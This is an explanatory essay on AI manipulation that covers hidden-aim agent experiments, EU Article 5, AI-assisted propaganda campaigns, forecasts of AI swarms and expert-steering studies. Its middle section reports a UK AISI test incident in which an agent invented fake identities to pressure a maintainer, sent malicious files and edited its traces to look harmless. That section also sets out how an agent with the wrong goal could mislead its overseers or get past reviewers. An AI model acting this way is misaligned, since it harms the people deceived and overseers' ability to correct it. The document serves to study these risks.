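In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how far an AI agent's hidden aim distorts people's decisions. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI agents and to either financial or emotional decisions. The financial group had to choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop for an imaginary customer. The emotional group chose ways of coping with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend and criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a tracker with a low price but an expensive subscription. Participants rated the options, talked with the agent for at least ten turns and rated them again.

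All the agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and received the participant's personality scores. The neutral agent had instructions to help. The manipulative agent had a hidden incentive that gave it 100 points for steering the person to one harmful option, 50 for either of the other two and none for the good one. A third agent had the same hidden incentive plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

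| Share of decisions that switched to a harmful option | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives different financial figures, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with the hidden aim. The table uses the figures from the results section, which, unlike those in the abstract, match the reported effect size.

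This is good evidence of distortion in the sense of Article 5, because the neutral group shows what people would have decided otherwise. Of every 100 financial decisions, about 61 moved to a harmful option under the hidden aim, and about 28 would have done so anyway. If the hidden aim never steered anyone away from a harmful option, it accounts for the other 33, a little over half of the 61. An authority looking at one customer's complaint could not tell whether the hidden aim had changed her decision, but it would not have to, because a likely effect is enough under the law.

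The results also bear on the philosophers' dispute. Few people seemed to notice the hidden aim. In the financial problems, 13.2% of those who met the manipulative agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, and 86.8% found it helpful. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about motives directly, so some participants may have had suspicions they did not mention. When the agent had the list of strategies, 28.9% mentioned such signs, yet it was about as effective as without the list. This casts some doubt on the idea that manipulation depends on staying hidden, although the researchers did not check whether the people who noticed were the ones who gave in.

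The agent with the list rarely fabricated information, doing so in 3.9% of its financial replies and 1.9% of its emotional ones. It relied far more on making people feel good, which it did in nearly half of its emotional replies.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to do damage and that manipulation needs no special expertise. The second conclusion is slightly overstated, because even the simpler manipulative agent had instructions to consider the vulnerabilities associated with each participant's personality. The study also doesn't show that significant harm would follow, because participants didn't spend their own money and the researchers excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, some of whom Article 5 is meant to protect. Since the researchers gave the agents their hidden aims, the results don't show how often commercial chatbots have such aims.

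### Whether the ban would cover a companion chatbot

Most companion apps offer company rather than push a particular purchase, and the worry is that people come to depend on that company. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran a month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, which try to build a personal bond with the user. Participants became more attached to the chatbots over time, even as they enjoyed the conversations less.

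Addiction researchers draw a similar distinction between wanting and liking, since an addict may crave a drug that no longer gives much pleasure. The trial's result could be an early sign of something like that, or it could be what happens in many ordinary friendships, where the novelty wears off and the bond deepens. Whether the attachment is unhealthy depends on what else happens in the person's life, such as whether they sleep less or stop seeing friends.

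According to the European Commission, the ban can apply to a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make people dependent, encouraging addiction-like behaviour and potentially causing harms such as suicidal behaviour. It does not apply to one that uses human-like features to be more engaging, if serious harm, unhealthy attachment and dependency are unlikely.

The trial's main finding alone would probably not bring a relationship-seeking chatbot under the ban. If a company designed it to keep people coming back by playing on their loneliness, an authority could argue that it used a manipulative technique. It could also argue that people who return to something they enjoy less are not deciding freely, although people also choose to keep going to the gym when they enjoy it less. Significant harm would be the hardest condition to establish. The harm need not have happened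 yet, but attachment after a month falls short of serious psychological damage. An authority would want evidence of distress when users try to stop, or company documents showing that the developers expected such distress. In May 2026 the European Commission said only that companion apps might fall under Article 5 if they manipulate people or exploit vulnerabilities harmfully, and that it would monitor them.

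In September 2026, the Commission proposed a rule to protect children that has a lower threshold for violation. Under the KIDS Act, as Roeingh (2026) describes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, companion apps open to minors must not simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh notes that the AI Act was not designed with such relationships in mind, and asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. Month-long trials are a start, but researchers would have to follow children for longer and could not ethically try to make them dependent.

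Some ethicists would go further and ban manipulation of adults regardless of the outcome. The usual reply is that such a ban would also cover influence that is welcome or harmless. The European Commission gives several examples that the harm condition now protects. A therapeutic chatbot may use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. A company may send its staff fake phishing messages, which exploit the same biases as real ones, to teach them to recognise an attack. A music service may detect its listeners' moods and pick songs to suit them.

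Consent could protect some of these cases instead. The smoker can agree to the subliminal techniques beforehand, as can someone using them to learn a language, another of the Commission's examples. Staff can agree to occasional phishing tests without knowing when one will come. Article 5 already contains a rule of this kind. Its new ban on generating intimate images of adults, which Jarovsky quotes, depends on whether the person gave explicit consent and does not require proof of significant harm.

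A consent rule would work less well for companion apps. A user may freely choose a warm and attentive chatbot in the first week without knowing how attached they will be by the fourth. The app could ask for consent again then, but the attachment may already have affected the user's judgement.

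## A state-backed propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

People cannot consent to influence if they do not know who is behind it. DC Weekly looked like an American news site, but in December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that it was part of a Russian influence operation. Its operators had started using AI to write articles in September 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site before and after that change, the first such comparison for a real campaign.

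### How the site worked and when it changed

DC Weekly had a professional template, made-up journalists and a constant supply of news. The news was probably mainly cover for over a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One was a false story that President Zelenskyy had bought several luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. Anyone who looked up the source would have found what seemed to be a working newspaper. Researchers call this technique narrative laundering, because a false story looks more legitimate once an apparently independent outlet has published it.

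Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied their everyday news word for word, largely from The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and RT, a Russian state broadcaster, often changing little more than the name of the original outlet. From that day on, Wack and colleagues could no longer find the site's sentences anywhere else online. Many articles still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories that other outlets, now mostly Fox News and Russian state media, had published on the same day. One article from that first day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

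Other articles included stray notes from the model that revealed some of the operators' instructions. According to one note, the article favoured Republicans and Trump and put Democrats and Biden in a negative light. Other notes included a score for the source story's importance, with reasons, which suggests that the operators also used AI to choose which stories to rewrite.

### Volume, range and persuasiveness

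Wack and colleagues downloaded a nearly complete record of the site before its exposure and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch to AI, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had slumped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used earlier, busier months as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the effect of AI. They cannot rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as staffing.

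The team measured range with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates what share of each article belongs to each group. The model used 28 groups, or topics. The team then calculated each article's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. An article on a single topic scores 0, and the score rises as an article divides more evenly among topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. With natural logarithms, that is roughly the difference between an article split 92–8 between two topics and one split 83–17.

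This is weaker evidence of a broader site than it may seem, because it measures how much each article mixes topics. A newspaper with one article purely about football, one about tax and one about the weather would average 0 despite covering three subjects. The new sources are better evidence of broader coverage, since the operators had previously relied on a few partisan sites that covered a narrow range of subjects. With AI, they could take a neutral report from a mainstream outlet and add the slant themselves.

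The subjects of the articles also changed. The researchers had a language model score each article from 0 to 1 on statements such as "The text mentions guns". Between June and October, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, while the score for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. The increases for guns and crime remained after the team controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, so the war that began in Israel that October does not explain them. The operators may have wanted more crime stories, or they may have got them as a side effect of switching to Fox News.

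To measure persuasiveness, Wack and colleagues surveyed 880 American adults. They picked ten articles at random from each period, all about the war in Ukraine so that the site's change of subjects would not distort the comparison. After reading, participants rated their agreement with the article's main claim and the website's credibility. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI-assisted ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility ratings differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was not significant either.

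A non-significant difference does not prove that the articles were equally persuasive, especially with only ten from each period. But the p-value for credibility, 0.513, implies that a difference of more than about 0.05 in either direction is unlikely, so the operators probably increased their output without losing much credibility. The result also fits an earlier experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), which found that GPT-3's articles could sometimes be as persuasive as real foreign propaganda if a person edited the instructions or selected the best output.

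The people running DC Weekly did not need AI to improve their articles, because most of the articles only had to make the site look like a newspaper when it ran a propaganda story about yachts.

### What AI adds to an operation

For security specialists, an operation can become more dangerous even if no single message persuades any better.

One reason is cost. At its height in 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months of the study. The comparison is rough, because nobody outside the operation knows how many people worked on the site, and copying or rewriting news is easier than running hundreds of fake accounts. Cheap content also makes exposure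 less of a setback. In the months after the BBC's report, similar sites appeared that posed as news outlets from other American cities. An investigator quoted in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) thought AI had lowered costs enough for many more firms to sell influence campaigns as a service.

AI also makes it easier to vary a message. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* uses the term "CopyPasta" for campaigns in which many accounts post the same text to exploit people's tendency to believe claims they have seen repeatedly. A language model can write the claim in a hundred different ways, so readers still see it repeated but not in identical posts. A model can also rewrite text in another language, as one did when DC Weekly published English versions of Russian state media reports.

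AI made the operation harder to trace in one way and easier in others. Before the switch, anyone could find the origin of a DC Weekly article by searching for one of its sentences, but afterwards researchers had to match facts and pictures. However, the AI also left those stray notes in the articles, and operators who use a commercial chatbot leave a record of their plans with the company that runs it.

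Some operators still don't use AI to write their articles. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the International Burke Institute, a bogus think tank it exposed in August 2026, and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

### How the Breakout Scale measures impact

Outside researchers rarely know what an operation is trying to achieve, let alone whether it has succeeded. In *The Breakout Scale* (2020), the investigator Ben Nimmo proposed judging operations by how far their material spreads, which outsiders can observe as it happens. His scale has six categories. The last column of the table follows an invented example, a forged memo about plans to close a city's hospital.

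| Category | How far the operation spreads | The forged memo |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Circulates in one local Facebook group |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Reaches Facebook groups for parents and football fans |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Also spreads among different groups on X and TikTok |
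| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | The city's newspaper reports it as news |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it | A candidate for mayor repeats it in a speech |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | The council holds an emergency vote on hospital funding |

By these definitions, the yacht story would reach at least Category Five, because members of Congress repeated it. But some who shared it may already have been hostile to Ukraine, and the scale would give the same result if they all were. Brookings, which published the scale, presents it as a way to assess impact without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour. Wack and colleagues' survey has the opposite limitation, since it measured agreement among people the researchers had asked to read the articles, but not how many people would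 otherwise have come across them.

Ratings can also change with new evidence. OpenAI first placed one Russian operation in Category Three, largely because of its apparent partnerships with other media. When the company looked again in 2025, the main X account for the operation's "Newstop Africa" brand had 172 followers, and none of its posts seemed to have more than four retweets.

### What operators did with AI in 2026

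In May 2024, OpenAI published its first report on influence operations that had used its models, covering five operations. None scored above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, told reporters that AI helped with volume and translation but not with the main difficulty, distribution. Michigan Public (2024) quoted him as saying that operations still had to get their content in front of people in a credible way.

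OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one about the war between the United States and Iran. OpenAI rated them Five and Four, the first high-impact campaigns it had reported, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

The Russian operators seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, some of which took credit for other people's work. They also used it to forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake recordings. In one, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. But AI-generated fakes were a minority of the workload, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence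 campaigns* (2026). The operators also ran a research centre whose Latin American staff apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026).

OpenAI thought one scheme had reached further than any other it had come across. It began with emails to schools in Peru in which the operators, by their own account, posed as education officials and asked the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that at least one school did so. After a Polish news report about it, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested refusing entry to people who professed support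 for Bandera. A school event is arguably a "concrete action" that belongs in Category Six, so even a scale based on observable facts leaves room for judgement.

The Iranian operation depended more on AI. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets carried almost 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though that doesn't show how many read the articles. The operation's social media comments attracted little attention. Darren Linvill, a researcher on the DC Weekly study, told NPR that a few years earlier an Iranian operation would have found it much harder to write text that legitimate outlets would publish.

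A Chinese campaign from earlier in the year shows that using AI for many tasks does not guarantee a wide audience. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts, produce code to log in to several platforms automatically and polish reports on their own work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes one cluster that blamed data centres for raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI placed another cluster, which posted about technology and tariffs, in Category One.

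Three campaigns are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit Nimmo's point about distribution. The operators with the widest reach used the existing audiences of newspapers, schools or a politician. OpenAI said the Russian and Iranian operations closely resembled complex operations from before AI, but that AI had made some of the work easier.

### The forecast of AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) argues that AI could soon help with distribution as well. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different voices, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work on several platforms.

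Suppose a town's residents discuss a planned wind farm in an online group, and thirty of the members are AI agents that have spent months chatting about football and rubbish collection. When the wind farm comes up, one agent worries about birds, another about house prices, and a third says she no longer supports the plan. A real resident sees thirty neighbours who seem to have reached the same conclusion independently, but one operator chose it for all of them. The posts don't have to be especially persuasive, because people are often influenced by what others around them seem to think. The operator could also test thousands of variations and keep those that get the best response.

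Schroeder and colleagues contrast this with the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The paper attributes this partly to the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. It presents the harms as conditional and acknowledges that people may respond by moving to smaller communities or relying more on trusted news outlets.

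However, most of the operations exposed so far reached few people, with or without AI. The evidence from October 2026 also points away from swarms. OpenAI found that campaigns to place stories in established media reached a wider audience than those built on fake accounts, and the Russian one relied on people it had hired. Trials have shown that AI can change minds in conversation, but a swarm would first have to be accepted in communities where people pay attention to it.

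Defenders of the forecast can reply that exposed operations may not be typical. Investigators are more likely to catch careless operators, such as those who publish an AI model's notes to itself. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models, so it can't see an operator who runs a downloadable model on private computers. A swarm that varied its wording and timing would lack the synchronised activity that detection tools look for. In 2025 the US government also cut several offices that had exchanged information with companies about foreign operations, according to Axios.

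Another part of the reply is that public reach can be the wrong thing to measure. OpenAI placed the public side of an operation that used the name Focus Lens News at the low end of Category Two, but had too little evidence to judge its covert side, which included social engineering. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that seek to go viral but is limited for those that do not depend on wide exposure. The pro-Russian Pravda network may be one of the latter. It duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, and Schroeder and colleagues believe it is aimed at the programs that collect training text for language models. If they are right, its claims could later reach people through a chatbot's answers despite the websites' low traffic.

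Published cases may also be more serious than average because companies choose which ones to report. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that its case studies show the most notable and novel activity the company has found rather than typical misuse. Companies may miss the most skilful operations and leave out many of the weakest, and nobody knows which omission matters more.

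This uncertainty weakens the objection, but it is not evidence that large swarms already exist. To find out whether they do, Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor coordinated activity continuously, submit to public audits and give independent researchers access to data. They doubt that platforms will do enough voluntarily, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that advertising revenue depends on.

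## AI agents that deceived people during a British security test

In July 2026, an AI agent taking part in an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) created several fake identities that nobody had asked for and used them to put pressure on a real programmer. The people it tried to manipulate had not volunteered for any experiment. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August. Alignment researchers had argued for more than twenty years that an AI system might try to manipulate people who stood in its way.

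### What the agents did

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise on two simulated computer networks, in which an agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding protected data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. To test what a capable attacker could do with each model, it gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. The public cannot get the models in this form.

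In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, most of them part of one sustained effort by an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then invented several people and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to other people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

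Two of the 19 actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine runs must have used Mythos 5. That is 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 21%, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. The 21% is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left.

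AISI noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, three days after it began, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff found the malicious code proposal, stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They then searched the records of all the runs for similar behaviour. AISI acknowledges that it had no real-time monitoring designed for the exercise, which could have caught the agents sooner.

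The persuasion failed. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although it says some actions had limited effects. It also says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, and no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent. One maintainer's refusal cannot show how often such pressure would work, and AISI's trials against expert human persuaders are a better guide.

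It was not the first such incident, and AISI refers to recent ones reported by OpenAI and Anthropic. In mid-July the AI platform Hugging Face had reported an intrusion by an autonomous agent system, and OpenAI confirmed that its models had carried it out during an internal test. Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face case was an attack on infrastructure, whereas AISI's agents also approached individuals. The legal news service Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' models, but that is hard to reconcile with AISI's account, which is mostly about AISI's own mistakes. GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service.

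### How manipulation could defeat oversight

The alignment argument is about a system whose goal differs from the one its developers intended. Suppose a company trains an agent to maintain its software and rewards it when users report fewer faults. The company wants fewer faults, but the agent has learned to pursue fewer reports. It can reduce reports by fixing faults or by making the report form harder to find. To do the latter, it needs an engineer to approve its access to the website.

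The permission system may be impossible to break into, but the engineer decides based on what she believes, and most of what she believes about the agent's work comes from the agent. If it tells her that the form is causing crashes, she may approve the change. To mislead her, the agent only has to choose actions by whether they lead to fewer reports and be able to predict how she will respond. It doesn't need ill will towards her or a liking for deception.

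Unlike the victim of an ordinary fraud, the engineer is also the person who would have noticed that the agent had the wrong goal and arranged to retrain it. Once she believes its account, the agent keeps that goal and can use the same method for the next request.

Each step in this argument can fail. Training might not produce such a goal, or might produce it along with a strong tendency to tell the truth. The engineer might check the crash records herself. The argument shows that a system with the wrong goal would have a reason to mislead its overseers, but not how often such systems will exist or how often they will succeed.

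People had told Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the risks of advanced AI, that they could contain a superintelligent AI by keeping it in a sealed computer and refusing to let it out. In 2002, he tried to test whether people would keep refusing. In his AI-box experiment, he played the AI and exchanged text messages for at least two hours with a "gatekeeper" who was sure they could refuse. He reported that his first two gatekeepers both let him out. He later played three more rounds for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. Five conversations between humans, with no published transcripts, are weak evidence about AI, but they suggest that a person's confidence in being able to refuse is a poor safeguard.

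Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* included social manipulation among six abilities that could make a superintelligent system very powerful. Bostrom also argued that a system might behave well while it was too weak to resist correction, in which case its overseers could learn little from its good record. In 2023, *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, listed nine dangerous capabilities, with deception and persuasion as separate items. It proposed that developers test both whether a model has these capabilities and whether it is inclined to use them. The proposal treated manipulation as something to look for in existing models, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky had mostly written about future ones.

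Anna Gausen, a researcher at AISI, makes the argument more general in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025). She argues that influence on people is "foundational" because it is a weak link in many other threats. One of her examples is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. A system that cannot copy its weights out of the company's computers might persuade an employee to do it. She thinks alignment researchers have paid too little attention to this.

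How much an agent gains by deceiving an employee depends on the other safeguards. If the employee needs a colleague's approval and the network blocks very large transfers, persuading one person achieves little. If an agent can mislead each of two reviewers one time in ten, and their errors are independent, it gets past both one time in a hundred. But if both rely on the same report from the agent, they will often make the same mistake, and the second approval adds much less protection than it seems to.

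### How far the incident supports the argument

As far as anyone knows, the agents at AISI did not have a goal of their own. They were trying to solve the challenge AISI had set, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product. The incident therefore supports only the part of the argument in which a system tries to influence a person who is blocking its path. It provides no evidence that training produces systems with unintended goals.

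The maintainer was also protecting a software project rather than overseeing the agent, and had no power to correct or retrain the model. An alignment researcher would worry more about the agent's attempt to cover its tracks after the public challenge. An agent that does this to strangers might also do it to its developers, although that is a guess about a different situation.

Sceptics can also point to the test conditions. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly concluded that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the exercise. Nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. A company that hires human security testers normally gives them written limits, and if it didn't, it would be partly to blame for what they did.

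These conditions explain only part of what happened. Some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge as intended. The missing filters help explain why a model would write malicious code, but they are less useful for explaining why it would invent people to vouch for the code. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed the missing prohibitions. Most human testers would know without being told that they should not deceive strangers, and AISI had relied on the models' training to have much the same effect.

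AISI describes the evidence as mixed and can't yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed that it was in a fictional scenario. If it took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, its messages resembled a bluff in a game and are weaker evidence that it would knowingly deceive a real person, though the maintainer faced the same pressure either way.

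Despite these reservations, the incident is better evidence than the laboratory test in which Claude 3 Opus lied after researchers had told it to defend its goal at all costs. Nobody had told the agents at AISI to deceive anyone or suggested that deception would help. AISI says it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly without specific prompting. It plans to have METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently.

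AISI's remedies rely less on people being alert. It is restricting internet access during these exercises, adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

### Whether experts notice an agent's influence

The maintainer had good reason to be suspicious of strangers offering code, but people who supervise AI more often work with an assistant they know and find useful. In October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* tested how far such an assistant can steer experts on questions with no single right answer. Anthropic's account for general readers, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), attributes the study to the company's alignment team.

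The participants were 50 professional analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advice service for its members, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worth keeping.

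| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time, in farms that joined and farms that did not | Levels of productivity, adjusted for other differences |
| Which farms to assess | Those that had joined | All members |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | Larger producers more heavily |

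For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Its hidden instructions were to argue for that option, stay honest, and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. A fifth coin flip determined its view on the final recommendation.

Across the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. Without any influence, the figure would have been about 50%, because the coin was equally likely to favour either option. On average, participants chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when the agent favoured its rival, a difference of 72 percentage points. Assuming the agent never drove anyone away from the option it favoured, the opposite coin flip would have reversed about 72 of every 100 decisions.

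The agent's view on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the earlier choices had already done much to determine the recommendation. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), each of them could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the four coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

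Only 15% of participants mentioned the agent in any answer when they explained their choices, while 77% repeated at least one of its arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that six participants guessed the study was about the influence of AI, but nobody suspected that the agent's views had been decided in advance.

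The 15% figure is easy to overinterpret because people who are asked to justify a choice usually give their reasons without saying where they heard them. The repeated arguments are more informative. They show that a written justification can look like independent thought when much of it came from the agent. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Auditing decisions by reading people's stated reasons would have the same problem.

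### The study's controls and limits

The coin flips are the study's main strength. Because they led the agent to argue for each option about equally often, they rule out that people and agent agreed simply because one option was better. The researchers also ran the agent without an assigned view, and in 91% of those runs it chose the same five options. An agent in ordinary use therefore also favors certain options, which may be the same for every user.

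Another comparison provides much weaker evidence. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, with median times of 90 and 65 minutes. But only 11 analysts worked without AI, and they had chosen to, according to 新智元. The 55% would be six people. The agent may well have improved the work, but a comparison with so few volunteers cannot show by how much.

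KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, lists several limits. The study used only one task, with artificial data. The participants knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. An agricultural economist who answered to a real cooperative might well have resisted the agent more. The researchers registered their plan publicly only after the first 17 participants had started. The agent was also instructed to take a side, which an ordinary assistant might do less firmly.

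The study found no reliable sign that experience, education or trust in AI changed how far people followed the agent, though with 50 participants it could easily have missed a moderate difference. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), which observed 20 professionals taking a data-science hiring test with an AI agent, suggests that expertise may help with a different problem, catching the agent's errors. Participants who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often slowed down to check the agent's output. Experts may be good at catching an agent's errors and still follow its preferences, because checking for errors would not reveal that the agent favours one defensible choice over another.

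### Advice, deference and manipulation

The agent gave honest arguments in plain text that participants could inspect and reject, which is closer to rational persuasion than to manipulation. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, described the result as classic subconscious manipulation, according to 新智元, but that seems too strong. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment on hidden aims, by contrast, the agents steered people towards options designed to be worse. Most participants still called those agents helpful, though fewer than the 97.5% who called the neutral agent helpful in financial decisions, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026).

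The Anthropic study is harder to classify under Klenk's idea of manipulation as careless influence. The agent would have argued just as readily for the other option if the coin had landed the other way, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer that option. But it also had instructions to yield to clear evidence, which a careless influencer would ignore.

Many participants may not have been persuaded. Herdağdelen and colleagues say they cannot tell people who were convinced from people who merely went along. In 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When two options are equally defensible and the client is waiting, taking a competent colleague's suggestion is a sensible way to save time. That explanation fits less well when participants already had a view. If the agent disagreed with them, 60% switched sides, roughly 53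 percentage points more than when it agreed.

Whether a person is convinced by an agent or merely goes along with it may matter less for human oversight than it does to an ethicist. Suppose a researcher uses an agent to help decide whether a new model is safe to release. She has to choose which conversations to sample, what counts as a suspicious answer, how to treat borderline cases and whether to include answers that the developer has since tried to fix. Each choice has a defensible lenient option. If the agent suggests that option each time, she accepts it, and each one halves the count, 32 suspicious answers become 2. The agent can do this without lying, and a colleague who checks the work for mistakes will find none.

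The coin flips in the Anthropic study pushed people in no particular direction, so the study did not test an agent trying to get the model released, which would push the same way every time. The study did show that a person can remain formally in charge of an analysis while an agent settles most of it. The agents in AISI's exercise failed because the person they approached was suspicious, but an assistant that argues honestly for one side gives its user much less cause for suspicion.

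Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should present the strongest case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Either would help against a preference an agent picked up by accident in training, but would do little against an agent with a goal, which could deliberately make a weak case for the other side. KIberblick advises people to write down which way they lean before they consult the agent, which doesn't require the agent's cooperation. But the 60% who switched sides had also started with a view, so a written note would probably work best if someone else compared it with the final decision.

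## The British government's experiments on AI persuasion

In a July 2026 exercise run by AISI, an AI agent tried to pressure a programmer, who refused its code. The institute already had much better evidence of how well AI persuades, from two large sets of randomised trials run with university partners. The first, published in *Science* in December 2025, examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. The second, released in June 2026 and revised that November, set chatbots against champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Neither was designed to separate manipulation from honest argument, though both included checks of the chatbots' factual claims.

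### Size, training, prompts and personal data

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, studied 76,977 adults in the UK. Most of them talked with one of 19 AI models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers call the units percentage points, but they are points on the rating scale.

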